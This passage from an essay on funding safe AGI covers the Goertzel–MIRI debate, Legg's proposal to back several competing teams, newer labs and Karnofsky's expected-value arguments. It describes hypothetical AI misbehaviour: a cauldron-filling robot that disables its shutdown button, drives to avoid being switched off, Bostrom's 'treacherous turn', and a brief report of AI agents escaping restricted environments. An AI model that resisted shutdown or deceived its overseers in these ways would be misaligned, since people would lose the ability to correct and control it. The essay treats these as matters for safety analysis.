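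Goertzel answered that human values are fairly robust. They have changed throughout history, take many forms today and will probably keep evolving along with AGI. Yudkowsky had addressed a similar idea in his essay, where he did not object to a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits and called that a future in which things go right. But he argued that people who change their values for the better judge improvement by a standard that is itself a human value, and a machine without that standard would have no reason to change in ways people could approve of. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "fragile". Goertzel meant that human values survive change in human societies, which is true, while Yudkowsky was asking whether they would survive being copied, with errors, into something that isn't human.

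The danger also depends on how the machine pursues its goals, and a machine can do harm without ill will. MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, published a talk in which its executive director, Nate Soares, discussed a robot tasked with filling a cauldron. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Once it is 99 percent sure that the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.99. Another bucket might raise this to 0.999, so it keeps pouring and floods the room, because flooding doesn't lower its score. If somebody might press a button to suspend the robot before it finishes, disabling the button also raises its expected score.

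In his 2015 review, Goertzel replied that such examples count against some simple designs, not machine intelligence in general. He argued that an AI need not maximise a score and might absorb human values from living among people, though he conceded that it could learn the wrong lessons. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every AI must work like the cauldron robot. It is a weaker defence of OpenCog, which he described in the same article as "far more goal-driven than any human being". He added that OpenCog's formal goals would only guide its behaviour, alongside other processes that could lead it to redefine those goals, which raises the problem of drift again.

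### How much warning people would get

An essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996, and parts of which he later repudiated, contains a simple version of the case for a fast takeoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as capable as people take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

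2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would of course intervene. The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each took twice as much as the last, the extra speed would only make up for the extra work, and the doublings would stay two years apart.

Goertzel, who expected fairly gradual progress, thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. Such a system would give people a warning, but in 2015 he agreed with Bostrom that the step from human-level to radically superhuman AGI would more likely take years than decades. A theorist who waited for the warning might therefore have only a few years to solve a problem that a decade of work had not solved.

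AGI might also arrive sooner than people expect. In a comment at Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody has good knowledge of when it will arrive. As an example, he said that the physicist Enrico Fermi had put useful nuclear power fifty years away, two years before overseeing the first chain reaction. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) explained that he was concerned about superintelligence because so much was at stake, and that this did not mean he expected it soon.

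The third premise therefore supports starting theory early more than it supports stopping OpenCog. According to Goertzel, an AGI toddler would be far below the level at which a takeoff could begin, and nobody at the Institute had shown otherwise. The Institute's supporters could reply that nobody knew where that level was.

### Proof, and a design called GOLEM

Goertzel had several reasons for doubting that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof is about mathematical objects, and applying it to a physical machine takes assumptions. Physicists revise their theories, so a proof that relies on today's physics might become irrelevant. A proof also couldn't rule out aliens who are waiting to eat humanity once it reaches an IQ of 333.

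These objections apply to every engineering guarantee, yet people still prefer bridges with calculations behind them. In a conversation about strategy published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Muehlhauser compared safe AI to autopilot software, though he admitted the comparison was imperfect. Engineers want certain guarantees about what autopilot software will and won't do, so they choose a very different architecture from the one that would solve the problem with the least effort. He thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge". If so, the quickest design to build would be hard to give guarantees about, and someone would have to deliberately fund the alternative.

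Goertzel's next objection is more serious. Even if researchers could prove that a system will always pursue a given goal, they would still have to specify that goal formally, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "friendliness" into mathematics. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to do this directly. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he insists that they should not give a friendly AI their own favourite ideas, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agree. Goertzel called this a great science-fiction notion and incredibly infeasible. He proposed an alternative, coherent aggregated volition, but admitted that it was neither guaranteed to work nor neatly formalised.

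In making this objection, Goertzel conceded much of the second premise. He wrote that human value is complex, as Yudkowsky said, and also "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting". He saw this as a reason to teach an AGI its values instead of formalising them, while the Institute saw it as a reason not to build one yet. Each had found a real weakness in the other's plan, and if both were right, neither plan was safe.

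He also suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would be unpredictable to some extent. He made an exception for his own GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture), which separates the program that acts from the part that scores outcomes. One component searches for replacements for the acting program. Another predicts what the world would be like if each replacement were running, and the system scores those predicted worlds against its original goal. It adopts a replacement only if it scores better. This allows the acting program to change completely without changing the standard used to judge it.

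Goertzel thought GOLEM a possible path to provably safe AGI, and closer to a friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public. Muehlhauser agreed that it was clearly an AI safety idea. But predicting whole futures for huge numbers of programs takes so much computing that Goertzel did not know whether anyone could ever build GOLEM. It is also only a way to keep a goal through self-modification, so its designers would still need to know which goal to give it.

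### The argument nobody had written down

Goertzel was most annoyed that he could not find an argument to answer. When he asked for one, people around the Institute told him to study Yudkowsky's writings on LessWrong, where they said it was implicit. Michael Anissimov, a long-time staff member, promised to write up a systematic case but had not done so by March 2012. Yudkowsky's own essay on fragile value supports Goertzel's complaint. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that the full defence relied on three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and would take more than a day to summarise.

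Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a widely shared intuition without one. Muehlhauser more or less chose the third. He said the idea was commonly held at the Institute but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He planned to formalise the arguments and then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing, which might not be the Scary Idea.

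He and Salamon had already written a paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". It had three main claims:

- There is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100.
- If it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow.
- An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

Goertzel mostly agreed with the paper and found it almost too obvious. He thought its wording, "could destroy", was much weaker than "almost sure to destroy", which is what he remembered Salamon telling his students.

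Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first book-length treatment of the argument by an academic philosopher. It also explained why a machine that doesn't care about people might harm them, a step covered only briefly in Goertzel's four premises. Under what Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine can usually achieve more of its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays in operation, keeps that goal and gains resources. Machines with very different goals are therefore likely to seek the same things, which could bring them into conflict with people, who need many of the same resources and may try to switch them off. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win.

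In his review, Goertzel judged that Bostrom had presented the Scary Idea more rigorously and soberly than anyone at the Institute, but with arguments that were no stronger. Bostrom wrote that a "wide range" of goals would lead to these drives, and Goertzel asked whether that meant 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent. He also thought that a machine attached to its own identity might lose out to one free to create very different and more powerful successors. He saw no reason to consider the treacherous turn especially likely and suggested looking for it in experiments with simpler AIs. His general complaint was that Bostrom argued that something was possible and then wrote as if it were probable. He summed up the answer given in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" as basically "maybe".

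In his Econlib comment, Yudkowsky agreed that possibility means nothing by itself and that only probabilities matter. By then his institute, MIRI, had a version of the argument that relied on neither random minds nor proofs. In its 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI argued that the objectives people give an advanced AI probably won't match what they really want, that a mismatch will probably give the system incentives that conflict catastrophically with their wishes, and that the system could become intelligent enough to win such a conflict. This version is harder to dismiss by pointing out that engineers don't build minds at random, but readers still have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

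How likely disaster has to be depends on what one wants to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that a donor sees a 30 percent chance of a hard takeoff and, if one happens, a 30 percent chance that a system without a proven design would turn out disastrously. The chance of disaster is then 9 percent. That is far from almost certain, but most people would pay a good deal to reduce a 9 percent chance of extinction. At the end of the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel made the related point that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes a far stronger argument. He admitted that his own hopes for OpenCog also went beyond what he could argue for. On this reasoning, his objections are stronger against the commenters who wanted him to quit than against the Institute's requests for money.

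### What the money was to buy

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. Goertzel recalls that people in those years thought Yudkowsky might produce the solution any day. Yudkowsky came to see the problem as harder, and over time the Institute's plan changed from a breakthrough by him to a community of mathematicians working on narrower questions. Three of these questions took up much of the Institute's research.

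One of the research problems was decision theory. Suppose that two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. A program that treats its twin's choice as fixed will refuse, because refusing scores higher whatever the twin does, so both copies get 1. A better program would take into account that its twin will make the same choice, and both would cooperate and get 3. But to reason this way, it has to work out what would happen if it chose differently, even though its code already determines its choice. The researchers wanted a general theory of this kind of reasoning, because an advanced AI might well have to deal with copies of itself and with programs that can predict it.

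Another question was how an AI's goals could survive self-modification. An AI might switch on a successor only after proving that the successor will act safely. Because the successor will act on its own proofs, the first AI has to trust them. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent mathematical system of the usual kind cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. The AI can trust the proofs of a successor that reasons with a weaker system than its own, but this method does not let it trust one that reasons equally well. An AI that improves itself many times would need a way around this limit.

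The third was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who is unsure about the world but already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so is never in doubt about mathematics. Real programs do face such doubt because they often can't finish a calculation in time. A program trying to predict what its successor will do has the same problem. The Institute was therefore working on a gap that Goertzel himself had raised with Muehlhauser, when he objected that the foundations of probability assume unlimited computing power.

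MIRI's best-known answer is the paper *Logical Induction* (2016), which presents a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method works like a betting market. A share in a claim pays 1 dollar if the claim turns out to be true, and the share's price, between 0 and 1 dollar, serves as the claim's probability. The traders are computer programs, which can use any strategy that runs reasonably fast. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which settles more and more of the bets.

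A market might trade shares in a long series of claims, each stating that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, with a share paying a dollar if its claim is true. Nobody has calculated these digits yet, and no fast program can do better than estimate that about one in ten is a 7. If the market kept pricing the shares at 30 cents, a trader could sell one for each claim, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and make an average profit of 20 cents per share. A logical inductor is a market in which no fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum, so its prices for these claims must settle near 10 cents, well before anyone has calculated the digits.

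The paper proves that such a market exists and gives an algorithm for running it. Many other good properties follow from the one requirement: the prices settle down over time, they become consistent with one another, and the system comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. This last property makes the result relevant to friendly AI, because a machine that rewrites itself safely has to reason about its own reasoning. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the guarantees hold only eventually, not by any particular date. GOLEM had much the same defect. MIRI's defence was that it wanted to understand what good reasoning is before anyone engineered an efficient version.

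In the 2016 appeal, MIRI called the result a promising step towards a "fully naturalized AIXI". It had set itself the very ambitious goal of developing one by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on. A naturalised version would be part of that world and could reason about itself as an object in it.

The work was cheap by later standards. MIRI spent about $950,000 in 2014 and expected to spend $1.75 million in 2016, when it had seven technical researchers. It hoped to employ 13 to 17, which would cost $3 million to $4 million a year, somewhat less than Goertzel had wanted for OpenCog. Its autumn fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors toward a target of $750,000, and gifts later in the year made up the difference. Open Philanthropy added a one-year grant of $500,000, though its outside reviewers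 had been unenthusiastic about the research.

By this time MIRI was asking for less than proof. It wanted the first generally intelligent systems to come from designs that people understood well enough to align, or make pursue what people intend. It hoped to solve a weak form of the problem first, for limited systems, which humanity could then use to prevent AI disasters while it took its time over the full problem. The plan looks much like Goertzel's AGI Nanny. The Institute had suggested in 2012 that a Nanny would probably require solving the problem of stable goals. Goertzel had disagreed because he thought a Nanny could be well above human level without radically rewriting itself.

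### MIRI's change of course

MIRI did not reach its goal for 2020. Around 2017 it had started a second line of research alongside the theory it was publishing, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default. In December 2020 it reported that this newer work, by then its main research effort, had been disappointing and that it was looking for other approaches. Its largest project had failed by its own account, but it was not passing judgment on logical induction in particular, which belonged to the published theory. Work on that theory continued on a smaller scale. Because so much of the newer research was private, donors had little besides MIRI's own account to judge it by.

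In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy, public communication and research, in that order. Its leaders had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built a superintelligence, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the Scary Idea in its strong form, now directed at the large neural networks that companies were training rather than at small projects such as OpenCog.

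MIRI still held, at least in substance, the four premises that Goertzel attributed to it, but it had given up on the fifth, that the theory would arrive in time. Since then, donations to MIRI have gone mostly to the attempt to stop AGI, and much less to the mathematics that its supporters wanted to fund first in 2011.

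## The case for backing several competing teams

In an August 2009 blog post called "Funding safe AGI", Shane Legg suggested that people who wanted safe AGI should fund several projects instead of searching for the right one. Legg was a computer scientist who had worked with Marcus Hutter on AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent. He proposed a parent organisation that would act as "a kind of AGI VC company". Venture capital (VC) firms invest in many young companies in the hope that a few successes will pay for the failures. The parent would back several promising teams, drop any that made no progress and take on new ones with new ideas. In the background, people would develop general ideas about AGI safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

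Donors to OpenCog had to believe in CogPrime, and donors to the Singularity Institute had to believe that theorists would finish in time. Donors to Legg's fund would have to believe only that someone competent could tell whether a team was advancing or had stalled. Goertzel had said that if he had $100 million to give, he would first need to study the candidates. Legg's fund would do much of that study as it went along, by paying teams and watching what they did.

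### Why one team would probably fail

Legg, looking from outside, said the Institute seemed to regard AGI as so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could produce anything safe. He called this a bet on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it almost certain to fail. Nobody knew how to build AGI, so any single team was likely to be pursuing the wrong approach. A team that insists on proof also has to reject most of the designs its rivals can try, so it will probably finish after them even if its ideas are good.

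Legg gave a further reason in an interview for Kruel's collection of expert opinions. Researchers, he said, did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work. He thought some theoretical issues were worth studying, but that any abstract analysis of safety would be "very shaky" until researchers understood AGI concretely. If so, the Institute risked accepting a heavy constraint that might turn out to be the wrong one.

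His description of the Institute fits it better after it stopped funding OpenCog. Until then, it was funding both OpenCog and Yudkowsky's theory, so it had a very small portfolio of its own.

A made-up example shows why several teams might do better. Suppose that each of five teams has a 10 percent chance of building AGI and that their chances are independent. All five fail with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

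1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If each team has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five teams succeeds is 41 percent. Each new team adds less than the one before. The fifth adds under 7 percentage points, and doubling the number of teams to ten raises the total only to 65 percent.

The result depends heavily on the teams' chances of success being independent. Suppose instead that all five teams rely on one assumption, such as that a certain kind of learning is enough for general intelligence, and that it has a 20 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 50 percent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each team still has a 10 percent chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19 percent. A fund that wants the full benefit therefore has to look for teams that disagree with one another,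 and it may have to pay for some whose ideas its advisers think are wrong.

The example also assumes that there is enough money for five full teams. If a donor divides one team's budget among five smaller teams, each needs only about a 2.1 percent chance of success for the five together to match the original 10 percent. But some projects have a minimum size. Goertzel's smallest workable team was 33 people, and a fifth of his budget would have paid for six or seven.

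Five teams that each cost $1 million a year would cost $50 million over ten years, but dropping two after two years and two more after four would cut the total to $22 million. The fund keeps its 41 percent chance, however, only if it never drops a team that would have succeeded, and early progress can be a poor guide. CogPrime was supposed to show little of its power until its parts worked together, so a fund with Legg's rule would probably have stopped paying for OpenCog within a few years. Judging by what OpenCog later achieved, little would have been lost. But the same rule could also have ended support for deep neural networks in 2009, three years before the image-recognition network AlexNet led much of the field to take them seriously.

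### More teams, more danger

Backing several teams raises the chance of disaster as well as the chance of success. Suppose that each of five independent teams has a 10 percent chance of building AGI, and that any AGI they build has a 30 percent chance of being disastrous. One team then has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster, while five have a chance of 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. Funding all five instead of one makes success about four times as likely and disaster nearly five times as likely.

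*Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a post that appeared after the AI company Vicarious raised $15 million, considers such a case, in which the deal sets off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that money went to basic AGI research, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work. The post treats this as one of the worst cases, because the companies would have strong incentives to build AGI but no strong incentives to make it safe. It also assumes that any company showing apparent progress could easily raise money for several hundred more person-years. That is a problem for Legg's plan, because a parent organisation can stop funding a team it considers dangerous, but if the team is doing well, someone else will probably fund it.

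The best reply for Legg's supporters is that AGI is coming anyway, so the fund's teams would mostly take the place of less careful ones. Suppose someone is certain to build AGI, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent if one of the fund's teams gets there first and 50 percent if anyone else does. Raising the chance that a fund team is first from 10 to 41 percent then lowers the overall chance of disaster from 48 to about 42 percent. This gain depends entirely on the assumption that the fund's teams are safer. If they are as careless as their rivals, the fund only makes AGI arrive sooner.

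Extra funding might not bring AGI much sooner. At AGI-09, a research conference held a few months before Legg's post, some attendees estimated when AI would reach various milestones. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that assuming vast extra funding changed their forecasts by only a few years. That makes a portfolio look less dangerous but also less useful. Even so, a few years could matter a great deal to people trying to finish a theory of safety first.

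### Safety work that starts late

Legg's plan begins concentrated work on safety only once a design is making serious progress. Yudkowsky doubted that this could work. In the 2013 conversation with Muehlhauser and others that Open Philanthropy published, he said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" that was about to destroy the world and giving its staff results that would make their AI safe.

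A parent organisation would remove part of this difficulty. Its safety researchers would already know the team, and it could make cooperation with them a condition of the first payment. But access to the team's work does not help much if the design cannot be made safe. A safe system may need a different architecture from the start, as in Muehlhauser's comparison with autopilot software. The parent might then have to tell its most successful team to start over, just when the team's other investors could expect a return.

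Legg told Kruel that the people who understood a human-level AGI would probably be the ones to scale it up well beyond human level, and that the machine was likely to improve itself only after that. This would give researchers some time to study a real design while people still controlled its growth. He did not claim to know how long this period would last. Self-improvement after it could be very fast, he said, or it could be impossible, because each gain in intelligence might take far more computing power than the last.

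Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, gave a different reason for not worrying about a late start. In a conversation with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), he argued that in any field a person with a computer will surpass unaided people before a computer does so alone. He applied this to the study of intelligence, arguing that people would probably have new tools for thinking about AGI before anyone built one, and that these tools could make the Institute's earlier work irrelevant. If he was right, a dollar spent on safety late might achieve more than a dollar spent early. But the people building AGI would have the same tools, so safety researchers would gain time only if they used them better.

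Legg still took the danger seriously. He told Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. On Halloween 2009, less than three months after his post, he gave a talk to about fifty people in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reported that the last of his 43 slides presented a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

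One of his worries counts against his own plan. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to take the risks seriously, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, which could start an arms race. Under his plan, the leading team would slow down to work on safety during such a race, which would be a very bad time to do it.

### A fund with safety ratings

In 2012 a LessWrong commenter proposed a version of the fund that would consider safety before handing out money. He wanted to invest savings in friendly AGI but could find no way to do it. He wrote that private investors were paying for most AGI research, and doing so for private ends. He suggested a group open to the public that would let people invest in a large pool of relatively safe AGI designs, with the Singularity Institute rating their safety. Since AGI research was taking off regardless, he wanted to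 speed up the safer designs relative to the rest. This is a form of differential progress, which means advancing protective research faster than research that only makes AI more powerful.

Another reader asked what business model would persuade people to invest, or whether companies would just add "and it will be FAI" (friendly AI) to an ordinary pitch. The commenter answered that AGI companies were starting with a narrower product that could earn money. DeepMind, for example, seemed to be working on AI for social games, and Vicarious on vision. He said the investor Peter Thiel's group had put money into both and that Thiel knew about the problem of friendliness. He could only speculate about what the founders had told Thiel. Muehlhauser asked the commenter to email him about the idea, but no such fund seems to have come of it.

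Ratings would have given teams a reason to think about safety early, while their designs were still easy to change. They would also have put the Institute in a strange position, because many of its supporters believed that only a provably friendly design was acceptable. Nobody had one, so a strict rater would have failed every applicant. A more lenient rater could have ranked the designs by how dangerous they were, but it would have needed a standard, and the Institute's research was not aimed at producing one. Investors might also have taken a high rating to mean that a design was safe, when it meant only that the design was safer than the others.

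### DeepMind

Legg did not start a fund either. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and it grew into one large laboratory. Google bought it in 2014. Now called Google DeepMind, it develops Gemini, a leading family of AI models.

DeepMind's early work followed a milestone that Legg had described to Kruel. Legg thought AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it perceives, and apply what it learned in one game to another. DeepMind first became widely known for a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, though it learned each game separately.

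DeepMind's success does not necessarily refute the argument for funding a portfolio of teams. DeepMind was not constrained in the way Legg objected to, and a donor in 2010 could not have reliably picked it out from other small companies with similar goals. Thiel's group backed both DeepMind and Vicarious, which was closer to Legg's advice than what Legg himself did.

A laboratory of DeepMind's size can do some of what the fund was meant to do. It can run several research groups, close those that stall, and move people to safety work when a system becomes powerful. But it cannot do this for competitors' designs, and since 2014 DeepMind has been part of a company with products to sell.

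### Who pays for other routes now

Large neural networks trained on text dominate AI today, but investors are also funding laboratories whose founders think something else is needed. The best funded of them is probably Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever set up in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI raised $1 billion in 2024, reportedly another $2 billion in 2025, and $7 billion in all before July 2026. That month the chipmaker NVIDIA also invested an undisclosed amount, which press reports put at $5 billion. SSI's LinkedIn page listed 33 people at the time, as many as Goertzel had wanted to hire for $25 million.

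Sutskever gave his technical reason in a November 2025 interview, which another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, summarised in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which laboratories made progress by adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). He expected more scaling to bring further improvement but thought it was unlikely to repeat the fundamental leaps of the past decade. He considered it one of the deepest problems that current models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He therefore thought AI was returning to an age of research.

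SSI is now scaling as well. The Next Web's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported SSI's announcement that its research had become "worth scaling" and that NVIDIA's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold in twelve months. SSI had no product or revenue then. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

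Yann LeCun makes a more radical technical claim. He considers large language models a dead end and wants to build "world models" instead, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on deep learning, and left Meta in late 2025. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

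A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, while a world model learns to predict how a situation will change, such as what will happen to a cup if a robot pushes it. This lets a system compare possible actions before it takes one. LeCun's preferred design, JEPA, predicts a more abstract description of a scene rather than every pixel of the next image, because much of that detail is unpredictable and doesn't matter. CogPrime's internal simulator had a similar purpose.

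The evidence so far is mixed. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 gave a proof in support of the JEPA training target but found that current models of this type are brittle. GPT-6 Astra has mastered the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that work on language models has stopped producing progress. LeCun could still be right that world models will learn more efficiently or handle physical objects better, and a reasonable chance of that is enough to justify including them in a portfolio.

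Other investors are making similar bets. In June 2026 Odyssey, which builds models that simulate the physical world, raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*. Amazon took part, along with the investment arms of NVIDIA and its competitor AMD, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Louis Castricato, one of the entrepreneurs in AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end.

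The Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit launched in Singapore in February 2026, is spreading a much smaller sum across many recipients. In June it announced a $42 million programme to support open-source AGI through grants to researchers and developers and investments in startups (Turner, 2026, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*). Its main concern is who controls AGI, more than which technical route leads to it. Sachi Kamiya, its director of venture and growth, wants large numbers of people to build AGI and objects to a few companies setting its price and deciding who gets it. The programme equals 0.6 percent of what SSI had raised before NVIDIA's investment, but it is larger than OpenCog's entire 2010 budget.

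### How much of Legg's plan exists

Many teams now have different ideas, and some investors hold stakes in several of them. NVIDIA has backed SSI and Odyssey and has announced a significant investment in Thinking Machines Lab, another developer of advanced models. 224 Ventures may come closest in form to a fund for backing several competing teams. It has more than $100 million, and LeCun has joined it along with Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Gemini. The fund writes cheques of $1 million to $5 million to young AI companies, and most of its own investors work in AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*.

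The teams are less independent than their disagreements suggest. SSI, AMI Labs and Odyssey all train neural networks, and only a few projects, such as Goertzel's Hyperon, rely heavily on logic and evolved programs. Relying on neural networks now looks fairly sound for building capable systems, but it is more worrying for safety. If the inner workings of large trained networks remain hard to understand, most of the portfolio will have that problem, and a fund could not escape it by switching among those teams.

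The field today has no equivalent of the parent organisation Legg described, which would have chosen the teams, supported general work on safety and then directed the final effort on the leading design. Today's investors compete with one another, and none of them can tell the whole field to stop and concentrate on safety when one laboratory gets ahead. Each team has to decide for itself how much safety work to do, and when.

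SSI promises to start safety work earlier than Legg asked. It says it develops capability and safety together, and its joint announcement with NVIDIA (2026) describes its aim as a "powerful and robustly aligned" AI. Outsiders can do little to check this, because SSI published no research in its first two years. NVIDIA saw some of the work before it invested, but it also sells the computers that SSI will use, so its approval is weak evidence about safety.

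LeCun sees much less need for a final safety effort. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When AI agents recently broke out of their restricted environments, he blamed bad design and poor human oversight, and called such incidents "totally preventable". Legg would surely have welcomed this argument for careful engineering, but he wanted a special effort because he thought ordinary care might not be enough for the first AGI.

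The Sentient Foundation (2026) said at its launch that it would work to keep AGI open-source and "aligned with humanity". The funding terms described in Open Source For You's *Sentient Launches $42M Fund To Power Open Source AGI* mostly concern the first aim. Applicants must keep at least one critical component open and show that it contributes to adoption, innovation or the growth of the open-source community. The article mentions no safety test. Openness lets outsiders look for faults, which is an advantage over SSI's secrecy, but it would also make Legg's last step harder, because once a critical component is public, neither the foundation nor the team that wrote it can withhold it while they make the design safe.

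## The case for withholding money until a project shows results

Legg's fund would have paid several teams and then dropped the ones that stalled, whereas Holden Karnofsky wanted evidence before the first payment. Followers of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. Between 2010 and 2012 he explained, at increasing length, why he did not recommend it.

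A donor can take this position without believing that OpenCog's design or friendly AI theory is wrong. He only has to think that nobody has given him good reason to expect this group to succeed, and that he can wait to donate.

### What Karnofsky asked to see

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute to decide whether its existing donors should keep giving (a "hold") or stop (a "sell"). He saw little that he considered impressive, meaning something that many people had tried and few had managed. Patents, technical publications or a product would have helped. He reasoned that people with rare insight into AGI ought to be able to produce something useful in a harmless area along the way, such as speech recognition or translation. The attempt would also test them against something other than their own intuitions.

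The Institute's staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They were less sure about products, because knowledge that helps people build AGI could help somebody build an unfriendly one first. They also attributed their thin record to changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare before deciding it was the wrong problem to work on. Karnofsky said he understood this but, as an outsider, would wait for the achievements, and the staff called that fair.

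Jaan Tallinn, who had begun donating to the Institute, thought the test was bad. In the May 2011 phone call, he and Karnofsky discussed whether the Institute should be producing commercial innovations. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, saying that a patient looking for a cure does not insist that it also be useful for something else. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might set it off. Karnofsky thought working on AI safety so early was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

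If Tallinn's figure is correct, good work on the problem is extremely valuable, but a donor can't judge from it whether the Institute's work was good. Karnofsky had already complained in 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's first post on the subject, that the arguments he heard for giving to such charities seemed equally persuasive no matter who did the work or what they proposed to do.

### Why a tiny chance was not enough

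Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the Institute had only a minute chance of success. He considered this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets it. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number so large that a simple calculation of expected value (probability times payoff) favours paying him.

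GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) contains Karnofsky's answer. He asked readers to choose between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, gets a similar result by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under this rule, the new restaurant would score

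(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 ≈ 3.97

and the older one about 4.70.

Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's impact in the same way. They should start from what they believe about donations in general and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose that the value of a donor's possible actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates that one action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. The donor should weight each figure by the inverse of its variance, which is 1 for his starting belief and 1/X² for the estimate. The adjusted value is

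(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1).

This is 0.5 for X = 1, about 0.1 for X = 10, and about 0.001 for X = 1,000. Beyond a certain point, a donor should pay less as the claim gets more extravagant.

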